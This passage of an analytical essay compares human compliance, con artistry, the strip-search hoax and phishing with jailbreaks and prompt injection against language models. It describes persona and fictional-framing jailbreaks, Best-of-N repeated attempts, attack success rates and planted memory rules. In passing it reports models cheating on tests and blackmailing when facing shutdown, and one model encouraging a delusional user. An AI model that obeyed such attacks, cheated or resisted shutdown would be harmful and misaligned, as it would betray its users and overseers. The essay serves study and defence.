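| Anchoring (0 = ignores the number, 1 = adopts it) | About 0.49 | 0 for known facts, about 0.95 for invented quantities |
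| Sunk cost (continuing because of past spending) | About 35 points | None |

The anchoring result may reflect reasonable inference rather than bias, since it is reasonable for a model to use the only number available if it has no other information about an invented quantity. The human case is less clear, because people anchor even when they have some relevant knowledge.

The missing sunk cost effect is relevant to commitment, since people who keep paying for a failing project because of what they have already spent are sticking to an earlier decision. If models yielded to commitment for the same reason as people, we might expect them to do this too. But Bose's scenarios made the right choice easy by stating that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective, and gpt-oss-120B was not one of the models in the Wharton study.

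Bose's results don't account for that study's findings, because its prompts never named the principle or the experiment behind it. They do cast doubt on the Milgram replications, because a model can recognise that setting even when the prompt doesn't name it. A fairer test would keep the escalating orders but replace the laboratory, the shocks and the memory test with a scenario the model could not have read about.

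The models almost never followed a crowd that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. But in the Wharton test of social proof, they became more helpful when told that students often looked into the same thing, which is some evidence that the question is an ordinary one. A model could therefore respond to social proof because it treats other people's behaviour as information, without any wish to fit in. In Asch's experiment, by contrast, many people gave in to the group even though they knew or could see the right answer.

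### What training on human text explains

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think training is the most plausible explanation. Models learn to predict text in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat family better than strangers, so they learn what usually follows each of these cues. Developers then train them further on ratings from people, who tend to prefer polite and cooperative replies. This may teach the models to give way to social pressure as a polite person would.

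The researchers told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, "compliance rates plummet", as they do in people who realise that somebody is trying to influence them. They also said that one model wrote, in its reasoning before answering, that the user was trying to butter it up. This could be something like human resentment, or the result of safety training that taught the model to refuse when it recognises an attempt to get round its rules.

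A model is also more likely to do something if told that a survey of people favoured it, but a survey of AIs has no effect. Social proof is supposed to work through the behaviour of others like oneself, and for an AI the closest equivalents would be other AIs. The result suggests that the model has learned how people respond to other people but hasn't applied the principle to itself.

Dolan's article gives no figures for either observation, and the pilot partly conflicts with the second. In the pilot, GPT-4o mini complied 96% of the time when it was told that 92% of other language models had agreed to insult the user, and 90% of the time when it was told that 8% had. The effect was small, but compliance could have risen by at most 10 percentage points.

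If models learn persuasion from descriptions of it, they may also learn the exaggerations in those descriptions. Bose found 83.3% conformity in gpt-oss-120B, more than twice the human rate. Textbook accounts of conformity experiments tend to dwell on the people who denied what they could see and say less about the many correct answers. A model that learned about conformity from such accounts would probably conform more than people do.

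The training explanation therefore predicts that models will respond the way writers portray people responding, which won't always match how people behave. It is also hard to test on commercial models, because outsiders can't change their training. Researchers could instead compare an open model before and after it is trained on human ratings. If authority and flattery work equally well on both versions, the effect comes from the text the model first learned from. If they work only on the later version, the effect more likely comes from the raters.

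### Lever, cause or outward result

Commitment is the clearest example of the same kind of technique working on both people and models. In both cases, the attacker makes a small request and then a larger one, and having granted the first request matters more than having promised to help. Authority and social proof are probably also examples, although some of their effect on models may come from making a request look innocent. The case for flattery is weakest, because it raised compliance by only 7 points and did worse than the bare question.

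The obedience experiments show less. In Ben-Zion's study and in Bose's named version of Asch's experiment, models produced the famous human result, but they may have been reproducing a story they had read, so the likeness may be only in the result. Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment doesn't reliably show even that likeness, since most of their models behaved quite unlike Milgram's participants in the condition closest to the original.

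The claim that models and people comply for the same reasons is harder to defend, partly because psychologists haven't settled why people comply. It is still unclear whether Milgram's participants were deferring to a scientist, serving a cause or just carrying on, so one can't say that a model obeys for the same reason they did. If Meincke and colleagues are right about training, human behaviour helped cause the model's behaviour, because people's responses to pressure shaped the text the model learned from. But the model's behaviour can come from human behaviour without working the same way. For example, a model with no job to lose can produce the same words as a person who gives in to a boss for fear of being fired.

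Evidence from inside the models could narrow this down, but so far it concerns other kinds of behaviour. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found internal representations of emotion concepts in a model and showed that they affect its behaviour. Strengthening "desperation" or weakening "calm" contributed to cheating on tests the model kept failing and to blackmail when it faced being shut down. Researchers could study persuasion in a similar way by looking for a representation of social pressure, checking whether a claim of authority and a small favour both activate it, and suppressing it to see whether compliance falls. If suppressing it reduced the effects of authority, praise and family ties but not ordinary helpfulness, models would have something that works like a susceptibility to social pressure. If each tactic depended on a different part of the model, "parahuman"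 would describe a set of learned habits that happen to resemble ours.

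## Whether role-play jailbreaks resemble the false settings built by con artists

In several of the Wharton prompts, the model played a chemistry student, and the persuasion took place inside that scene. A role-play jailbreak relies mainly on the scene itself. The user gives the model a part to play or a story to tell in which something it would normally refuse seems to fit. Con artists also surround their victims with invented people and places, but they hide that these are invented, while the user of a role-play jailbreak often says so openly.

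### Personas, stories and disguised requests

Giarrusso and colleagues distinguish three techniques, which attackers often combine. In role play, the user asks the model to play someone who would answer without restraint, such as a criminal or an AI with no rules. Fictional framing puts the request inside a story, a joke or an imagined scenario. Benign context framing presents the request as part of something respectable, such as academic research or a controlled experiment. When that description is false, the technique is ordinary pretexting, like the bug-bounty story in the Mexican case. The other two techniques don't require the user to lie.

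Role-play was popular with early jailbreakers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Their study, *Do Anything Now*, is named after a persona that users assigned to ChatGPT. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, which used role-play and other techniques and averaged 555 tokens. Five of these succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some successes were fairly mild, because the forbidden questions included requests for legal opinions and help with political lobbying, which the six models tested answered especially often.

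After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The update had apparently blocked familiar wordings more than the underlying technique.

Giving a model a role doesn't always make it less safe. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested 15 role prompts that users had shared, in a setting where attacks succeeded 14% of the time without a role. Depending on the role, that rate fell by up to 10 percentage points or rose by up to 50. The effect of the same role could also vary widely between models and attacks.

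### The assistant as a character

Some roles may work well as jailbreaks because a chatbot is already playing a role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. To predict text written by and about many kinds of people, the model has to learn how each of them would speak and act. Later training refines one character, the helpful Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. On this view, a persona jailbreak gets the model to write a different character.

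Some of the evidence comes from models that were trained to write insecure computer code without explanation and unexpectedly went on to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. A role-play jailbreak may exploit the same sensitivity to context, because writing something dangerous can look like good acting inside a story.

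Researchers can also look for characters in a model's internal activity. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found "persona vectors", patterns that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Strengthening a pattern brings out its trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method to whole characters. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. They subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. This gave them a direction, the "Assistant axis", and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

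Lu and colleagues then tried 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. To hold two of the models near their usual character, the researchers adjusted their internal activity $h$ as they produced each token:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

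The vector $v$ is the Assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the current activity $h$ lies along it. The threshold $\tau$ is a typical value of this measure for the Assistant. With a threshold of 5, the formula leaves a measure of 6 unchanged but raises a measure of 2 to 5 by adding $3v$.

This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. Given the starting rates above, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks would still have worked. The models were mid-sized and did no reasoning before answering, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

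The adjusted models could still play a role. In one conversation, a user asked Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who deals in inside information. With the adjustment, Qwen still took the part but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. So a model can, at least to some extent, play a character without abandoning the Assistant's rules.

But removing the role may do very little. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that role-play attacks on one small model still succeeded 79.5% of the time after researchers suppressed its internal signal for the persona. When they also strengthened the signal for refusal, the rate fell to 17.5%. The two studies are consistent if holding a model near the Assistant restores that character's reluctance to do harm, while deleting the persona only removes a distraction. The second study also found that, under a partial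 version of the treatment, some replies began with a refusal and then complied.

### The stages of a con

The linguist David Maurer interviewed professional swindlers for *The Big Con* (1940) and described their work in stages. The swindlers picked out someone with money, won the person's trust and introduced a supposed insider who knew a dishonest way to get rich. They let the victim make a small profit, found out how much more the victim could raise, and sent the victim to fetch it. After taking the money, they had to get rid of the victim without a complaint to the police.

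The most elaborate of these cons used a "big store", a fake betting shop or brokerage in which the staff and the other customers were all accomplices. In one version, an accomplice posing as an insider claimed to receive racing results before the bookmaker did. The victim knowingly joined a plot to cheat the bookmaker, without realising that the bookmaker was helping to con him. Victims' own guilt made them less likely to report the con.

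Schneier and Raghavan's essay on Schneier on Security gives "pig-butchering" as a modern equivalent. The name refers to fattening an animal before slaughter. A stranger befriends someone online, often over weeks or months, and eventually recommends an investment. The trading website and the profits it displays are fake, but the victim may be able to withdraw a little money at first, which serves the same purpose as the small win in Maurer's account. Such a website is much cheaper to run than a room full of actors.

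In both frauds, the setting is built to support a false belief. Everything the victim can see fits the story, and each payment makes sense if the story is true.

### The strip-search hoax

A telephone caller can build a false setting with far less. Between 1994 and 2004, a man who claimed to be a police officer called American fast-food restaurants and persuaded managers to search employees. More than thirty calls succeeded at McDonald's alone, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals opinion in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (Acree, 2009). Detectives estimated that there were at least 70 searches in as many as 30 states, according to WHAS11, a Louisville television station.

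The Kentucky case began on 9 April 2004, when the caller told an assistant manager that an employee had stolen a purse. She thought his description fitted an eighteen-year-old worker. At his instruction, she told the young woman to choose between being searched in the office and being arrested and searched at the police station. The caller then had the young woman's clothes removed in stages. The ordeal lasted more than three hours, and the young woman objected throughout.

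The people who took the phone reacted in very different ways. A cook spoke to the caller for several minutes, told the assistant manager that the situation was unacceptable and went back to work without stopping it. The caller then had the assistant manager summon her fiancé, who followed the caller's instructions for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted the young woman. A maintenance worker took the phone next, and he and several other employees worked out that the call was a fraud.

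Slow escalation probably helps explain the assistant manager's behaviour, because each step was only a little worse than the one before. The cook and the maintenance worker had not been through those steps, which may have helped them see how wrong the situation was. But the fiancé also arrived late, and his behaviour was the worst. Acree notes that the experts in the case all attributed the events to a strong instinct to obey apparent authority. That doesn't explain why some people on the same call refused.

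Nobody knows how many restaurants refused. Overlawyered's *Update on Ogborn v. McDonald's* (2009), a post on a legal blog, says that the caller would try dozens of restaurants until someone believed him. The known cases may therefore be the few calls that worked among many that failed, much as a published jailbreak may be the one that worked after many failed attempts.

Police disagreed about how much the managers were to blame. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Strip-search hoax creates headaches for restaurants*, a Massachusetts sergeant said police there saw the managers as victims too, while an Arizona sheriff called such managers "ignorant" and was willing to see them charged. Prosecutors later charged a Florida security guard over the Kentucky call, but he was acquitted.

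### Being deceived and playing along

The assistant manager believed that she was talking to a police officer. If the caller had said at the start that the officer was made up, she would presumably have hung up. In many role-play jailbreaks, the user says openly that the scenario is fictional and the jailbreak still works, so false belief can't be the whole explanation. The *HARC* results on role-play support this, since the story did not make the request look harmless to the model.

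If a character in a story accurately explains how to make a poison, a reader can use the explanation. Role-play by a model therefore differs from stage acting, where a person can safely play a thief because the necklace is a prop and its owner is in on the performance. A model that gives the explanation because a character is speaking makes the mistake of treating real instructions as a prop.

People sometimes make that mistake too. Some online quizzes ask them to make a "film star name" from their first pet and the street they grew up on. Everyone knows that the name is a joke, but the answers are real, and some websites use the same details for security questions. This is probably the closest everyday counterpart to a fictional jailbreak, because people give away information in what is openly a game that they would not give to a stranger who asked directly. The match is imperfect because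 people who answer the quiz usually haven't noticed that the information is sensitive, whereas the model in *HARC* still registered the harm.

A con artist also works by supplying false facts, which lead an honest or merely greedy person to do something disastrous for ordinary reasons, with no change in character. If Marks and colleagues are right, a persona jailbreak changes the character instead of the facts. The nearest human comparison might be an attacker who can't persuade a cautious clerk and so arranges for a reckless one to take the clerk's place. Marks and colleagues describe gibberish attacks as something like getting the author drunk, so that the Assistant is still the character being written but is written badly.

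Two observations suggest that a persona also wears off differently from a false belief. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. Qwen, playing the inside-information broker, drifted back towards the Assistant after answering enough ordinary practical questions, and then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The assistant manager in Kentucky spent much of the three hours away from the office and came back still convinced. A belief can survive an interruption because the person still thinks it is true. One conversation and one crime are too little evidence to confirm this difference, but researchers could test it by interrupting many role-play attacks with routine work.

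Models can also change gradually without any attack. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that coding questions kept models close to the Assistant persona, while emotional confidences and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who was becoming delusional, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. Nobody had assigned a role or planned a deception, so Qwen was more like a friend who gets caught up in someone else's excitement than the victim of a con.

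### When the setting is impossible to check

Defenders of the human comparison can reply that a model can rarely tell whether a situation is real, a test or a story. It usually has only the text, and an honest novelist and a liar who claims to be one may type the same words. A victim inside a big store has the same problem, because the con artists have arranged everything in view to mislead.

How much this excuses depends on what the user wants. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability $p$ that a request belongs to a harmless story. The expected harm of complying is

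$$p\,h_{\text{story}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{real}}$$

where $h_{\text{story}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are the harms in each case. Accurate instructions for a weapon are about equally dangerous once they are written down, whatever the reason for writing them. The two harms are then the same number, $p$ drops out, and the model doesn't need to know which setting it is in. But if an agent is deleting computer records, everything depends on whether the system is a practice copy or belongs to a government. The reply is therefore strong for agents that act in the world and for users who lie about their purpose, and weak for openly fictional requests for dangerous information.

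Being able to check doesn't always protect people either. The assistant manager could have hung up and rung the police station at any point in those three hours.

People can also lose their usual judgment in an unfamiliar role. The usual example is the Stanford prison study of 1971, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, and Zimbardo stopped the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. For decades, textbooks presented this as proof that a role can take over an ordinary person's behavior.

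Later criticism has seriously weakened that interpretation. In 2019, after studying the archives, Thibault Le Texier reported that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners. He also reported that the guards had not been told they were subjects themselves, and that the participants were almost never fully immersed in the situation. One of the harshest guards has said he was deliberately playing a character modelled on a prison film. A British study by Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, published in 2006, also put volunteers in a mock prison, but its guards did not become cruel in the same way.

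The critics' account of the Stanford prison experiment is more useful here than the original story of people overwhelmed by their roles. If the guards knew that the prison was pretend and caused real distress because the experimenters seemed to want it, they were acting much more like a model that complies with a role-play prompt. This is still weak evidence, because the study was small and badly controlled, and respectable scientists told the guards that their behaviour served a purpose.

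### Rules that hold in any setting

One defence against a false setting is a rule that applies whoever is asking. ABC News' *McDonald's Response* quotes a passage that the company said was in its manual, which told staff that "under no circumstances" should they search anyone, and that no real police force would ask them to. A manager who followed this rule would not have needed to judge whether the caller was genuine. But Acree found that the evidence supported a different account, in which the company knew about the hoaxes and chose not to train or warn its restaurants. A rule in a manual gives little protection to employees who have never had reason to think about it.

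Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, propose a similar rule for models. For a harmful request $q$ and any persona $p$, they want

$$\pi(\text{safe} \mid p, q) \approx \pi(\text{safe} \mid q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a safe reply. The persona may change the model's voice but not what it is willing to do, which is how a sensible actor treats a part. To train this, they used the model's own reply to the bare request as the standard and penalised it for departing from that standard when a persona was added. They combined this with examples of safe and unsafe replies and of ordinary helpfulness.

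Before training, attacks using kinds of personas that the training did not include succeeded 60% of the time on one small model and 30% on another. After training, both rates were about 5%. The models' scores for playing harmless characters barely changed, so they had not become safer by refusing to role-play. However, they did refuse more harmless requests, with the rate rising from 5% to 9% on one model and from 13% to 18% on the other. McDonald's could ban searches while disrupting almost no legitimate work, because its staff have no good reason to search anyone. A model needs a narrower rule, since most people who ask it for a story about a crime only want the story.

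## Who is fooled more often, and how much depends on the attacker's access

Phishing is easier to measure than the strip-search calls, since many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks. Developers and outside testers attack language models in a similar way and count how often the attacks work. But an attacker can do things to a model that hardly anyone can do to a person, such as trying a thousand times in an afternoon. A higher success rate against models could therefore come from the models' weaker judgement or from easier conditions for the attacker.

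### How often people click on phishing emails

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, sent its staff one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 19,789 employees, counting a click on an email's link as a failure. The failure rate depended heavily on the email's topic. Only 1.8% clicked the link in a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked the link in one about vacation policy.

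In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, though only one person fell for every email. These clicks did not come from a small gullible group. The totals for each email imply that employees received about 7.5 emails each and clicked on 12.7% of them. If every email had the same chance of fooling every employee, and earlier results made no difference, the share who clicked at least once would be

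$$1 - (1 - 0.127)^{7.5} \approx 0.64$$

The real figure was not far below that.

But a click is only the first step of an attack. A real phisher would still have needed the employee to type in a password, or the employee's computer to accept a harmful download. The hospital had also set its email system to let the fake messages through, whereas filters stop many real phishing emails.

Better-targeted emails can fool many more people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested four kinds of email on 101 volunteers recruited around universities. An ordinary scam email got 12% of recipients to click, and one written by human experts, which offered a research collaboration, got 54%. Emails that an AI system wrote by itself after searching the web for each person's work and interests also got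 54%. When a person helped the AI system, 56% clicked.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The volunteers had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click than a busy employee.

The same researchers tested whether models could recognise phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails when asked to judge whether emails were suspicious. It flagged none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18. The models did better when the researchers hinted in the question that something might be wrong. An agent that meets a malicious email halfway through another task gets no such hint, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would act on one.

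### How often current models give way

Success rates for attacks on models are hard to compare because testers count different things. A rate per attempt is the share of single attacks that work. A rate per target is the share of test situations in which at least one of several attempts works, so it rises with the number of attempts. None of the following tests measured a rate per attacker, which would be the chance that someone attacking a whole organisation succeeds anywhere in it.

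Most of the prompt-injection results that Schneier on Security quotes are attack success rates per target, with up to 15 attempts on each. They include 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the most robust non-Anthropic model) and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 3.1% also quoted for GPT-5.6 Sol is a rate per attempt.

A newer model did better still, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes it as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for hidden instructions. But Anthropic also found it somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, a weakness it shares with the managers in the strip-search hoax.

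Results are worse in other tests. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes attacks on models that produce compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 55.8% for the much older GPT-4o and 84% to 90% for three small open models. Attempts to override Sonnet 5's instructions never worked, and attempts to make it leak data worked 2% of the time, so some other types of attack must have worked much more often than the 10.7% average.

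In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, attackers took control of the agent in 19.6% of runs on average. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 8.4%, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An agent can resist an attacker's instructions and still do its job badly because of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an even lower rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

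How often an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. The rates varied about tenfold across the four settings Anthropic tested.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates per attempt. Fixed, mechanical disguises for a harmful request worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, in roughly 50,000 attempts on each. A single persuasive message, with no chance to learn from earlier failures, worked 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. On the two models tested with both attacks, the attack that resembles human persuasion worked at least about ten times as often as the disguises, which people would find meaningless.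 This may only mean that developers have trained hardest against the disguises, which are easier to produce in bulk.

Attackers and developers can also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are also for older models, which Anthropic has since upgraded to Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

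On these numbers, a single attempt on a leading model works about as often as the weaker phishing emails worked on hospital staff, and much less often than the most effective ones. Small and old models are fooled far more often than the staff were. But an agent that an attacker has taken over may already have done the harm, while an employee who clicks has only taken the first step. The comparison is also rough because the staff and the models were tested with different attacks.

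### People and agents on the same websites

Two studies from 2025 tested people and AI agents on the same dark patterns, which are website designs that push users into choices they didn't intend, such as an already ticked box that adds insurance. Companies designed these tricks to work on people, so the comparison should not favour people the way a test with gibberish would.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 600 artificial shopping and booking tasks, each with a dark pattern, and on 100 archived pages from real websites. Another 200 people did a share of them without knowing what the study was about. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live shopping, food and travel websites and tested five agents and 29 people on them. Of the 29 people, 25 believed that the tricks came from the websites themselves.

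| Share of tricks that worked | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| *DECEPTICON*, artificial websites | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| *DECEPTICON*, archived real websites | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| *SusBench*, live websites | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
| False claims of popularity in *DECEPTICON* | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
| False claims of popularity in *SusBench* | 9.1% | 6.1–7.4% |

People fell for about a third of the tricks in both studies, but the agents were twice as easy to fool as people in one study and no easier in the other. Different models can't explain this discrepancy, because both studies tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

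The small number of people in *SusBench* can't explain it either. Each did 10 to 20 tasks, which gives roughly 300 results. That is too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points between people and agents, so not detecting one doesn't prove that they are equal. But a gap of 30 or 40 points would have been obvious. *SusBench* also left out the 6% to 13% of cases in which an agent never responded to the trick. Even if all of those had been failures, the agents would have done better than in *DECEPTICON*.

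Part of the gap probably comes from how Cuvin and colleagues made their tasks. An agent tried each artificial website, and the software used its results to make the trick harder to avoid, but nobody adjusted the tricks to work better on people. The researchers limited this to one round to avoid fitting the tricks too closely to the agent. The agents also did badly on the archived websites, which the researchers didn't alter.

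I suspect it matters more whether the trick bears on the choice the agent has to make. In *SusBench*, a typical false claim of popularity promoted a free trial unrelated to the task, so an agent could simply decline. In one *DECEPTICON* task, an agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to hurry and buy a particular one, which gave it apparent evidence about which to choose. Testing the same false claim on both an unrelated offer and a choice the task requires would settle the question.

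Cuvin and colleagues also found that more capable agents were easier to fool. As the Qwen 2.5 vision models grew from 3 billion parameters to 72 billion, the tricks' success rate rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. Part of this increase could be because the 3-billion-parameter model was weak, reaching the user's goal only 11.7% of the time. In at least half of its runs it neither reached the goal nor fell for the trick, so it may often have failed at the task before the trick could work.

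More reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one example is harder to explain away. With little room to reason, the model closed the air-fryer pop-up and treated it as ordinary marketing. With much more room, it still closed the pop-up but later referred back to it and reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of a good product, much as people talk themselves into purchases.

How an agent receives a web page can matter more than which model it runs on. In *SusBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 84% of disguised advertisements when it worked from a plain screenshot, but only 47% when software drew boxes around the buttons, apparently because the boxes sometimes left out the word "Advertisement". With pop-ups, it did better with the software (93%) than with the plain screenshot (66%), because the software marked the hidden close button. The people in the study closed pop-ups by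 reflex, which worked well except when they needed to read a button's wording.

All these agents are at least a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 might do much better or show the same split between studies. In both studies, designs that hide something or make a choice for the user in advance were among the hardest for people, and in *SusBench* they were also the hardest for every agent.

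### What the attacker knows about the target

Attacks on models work far more often when the attacker has white-box access, meaning they can read the model's parameters. The gibberish suffixes of 2023 nearly always worked on the small model whose parameters the attackers had read, but hardly ever on Claude 2, whose parameters they couldn't read. Outsiders can't read the parameters of the leading commercial models, so white-box access doesn't explain the 2026 rates for Claude and GPT. It does help against open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

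The closest an attacker can get to reading a person's brain is a file of personal information. The AI system that Heiding and colleagues built found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets. Yet its individually tailored emails did no better than a single email that human experts wrote for a whole group, using only the fact that its members were students or researchers. That seems to have been enough information, though groups of 25 are too small to reveal a moderate benefit from knowing more. A list of someone's research interests also reveals far less than reading their brain would.

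### A thousand attempts

Repeated attempts turn a small weakness into a serious one. If each attempt works with a probability of 0.1%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 works is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A program can send a model 1,000 messages in minutes. Nobody could try 1,000 scams on one employee, but an attacker can try one scam on many employees. If each of 100 employees has a 5% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is

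$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

An organisation that needs every employee to resist is therefore in much the same position as a model that needs to resist every attempt. Mass attacks are also becoming cheaper. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the attacker has many targets.

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts don't affect each other. For employees, the second assumption fails as soon as somebody reports the email. If the security team deletes it from every inbox after 20 people have read it, the chance of at least one click falls to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The first assumption fails because some stories fool more people than others. With the hospital's least successful email, which fooled 1.8% of recipients, 100 employees would produce at least one click about 84%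 of the time.

With models, the first assumption fails because weaknesses cluster, as they seem to in GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on half of the targets and never on the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is 5%, so the simple formula predicts success on 99.4% of targets after 100 attempts, but the true figure can't exceed 50%. Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.5, for which The Decoder reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. From the one-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% after 100.

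*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* is the best-known study of how success grows with repetition. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues described a program that made random, superficial changes to a harmful request, such as altering its capitalisation, and kept sending new versions until one worked. It needed no information about the inside of the model. They found that the share of requests that succeeded within $N$ attempts, called the attack success rate or ASR, roughly followed a power law:

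$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ differ between models. If $b$ is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the left-hand side. An attack that has succeeded on 10% of requests would then reach about 32% with ten times as many attempts, 56% with a hundred times as many and 75% with a thousand times as many. The success rate rises much more slowly than it would if each attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, but it keeps rising, and the attacker can forecast it. Hughes and colleagues used the curve to predict results from a tenth of the samples.

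Two later papers, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) and *Escaping Alignment* (2026), discuss how this power-law curve can come from averaging over requests that differ in difficulty. The easy requests succeed early, and progress then depends on the hard ones. *Escaping Alignment* also reports that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success speeds up after enough attempts, but the paper attributes that speed-up to the limited number of requests in the test sets.

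Defences have improved a great deal since 2024. The fixed disguises in the red-team study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are the closest recent equivalent to these superficial changes, and they worked only 0.04% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 33% chance of at least one success. The true chance for a typical request is probably lower, since the few successes may have come from a few weak spots.

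Attackers can also learn from their failures. In the red-team study, the most successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 adjusted each message in response to the previous reply, as a fraudster does on the telephone. But when a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can see thousands of failed attempts from one account and close it. The developer can't see attempts on an open model running on the attacker's machine.

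### Targets that forget and targets that remember

Unlimited attempts are useful mainly because a model usually starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so a failed attempt doesn't make the next one less likely to work. A clerk who has just refused to reset a password, by contrast, will be suspicious if the same caller rings back a minute later with a slightly different story.

Hospital employees who avoided one phishing email were not much more likely to avoid the next, and a quarter of all employees clicked at least twice. But the emails used a different story each month, so these results show only that people who have met one trick may still fall for another. They don't show that people would fall for the same email after recognising it, which is the kind of forgetting that helps someone attacking a model.

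Giving agents a memory solves this problem but allows an attacker's instructions to persist between sessions. In a test from *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 found a rule in its stored files to recommend a particular credit card. It recognised that an attacker had probably planted the rule and refused to follow it. But it left the user to decide whether to delete the rule, so the rule was still there in later sessions and the agent had to recognise it again each time. A person who had recognised a lie would not normally keep it among their own instructions.

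### A thousand people and a thousand copies

If a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, an input that works on one copy may work on all of them, whereas 1,000 employees would differ in what fools them. This correlated failure changes the risk even if the average rate at which attacks succeed stays the same.

Suppose that each of $N = 1{,}000$ targets has a probability $p = 0.02$ of failing when an attack arrives. The expected number of failures is $Np = 20$ in either case. The spread around that average depends on $\rho$, the correlation between any two targets:

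$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{N p (1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

If the targets are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 4, so nearly every attack produces between 10 and 30 failures. If they are perfectly correlated, $\rho$ is 1 and the standard deviation is 140, because 98% of attacks do nothing and 2% subvert every copy. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 44.

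Whether independent or identical targets are worse depends on the harm. A bank can absorb 20 mistaken payments a day more easily than 1,000 on one day in 50, because 1,000 in a day might ruin it before anyone can react. But if the attacker needs only one success, such as stealing a password that opens the whole network, independent targets are worse. At least one of 1,000 independent employees is practically certain to be fooled, while identical copies would all resist 98% of the time.

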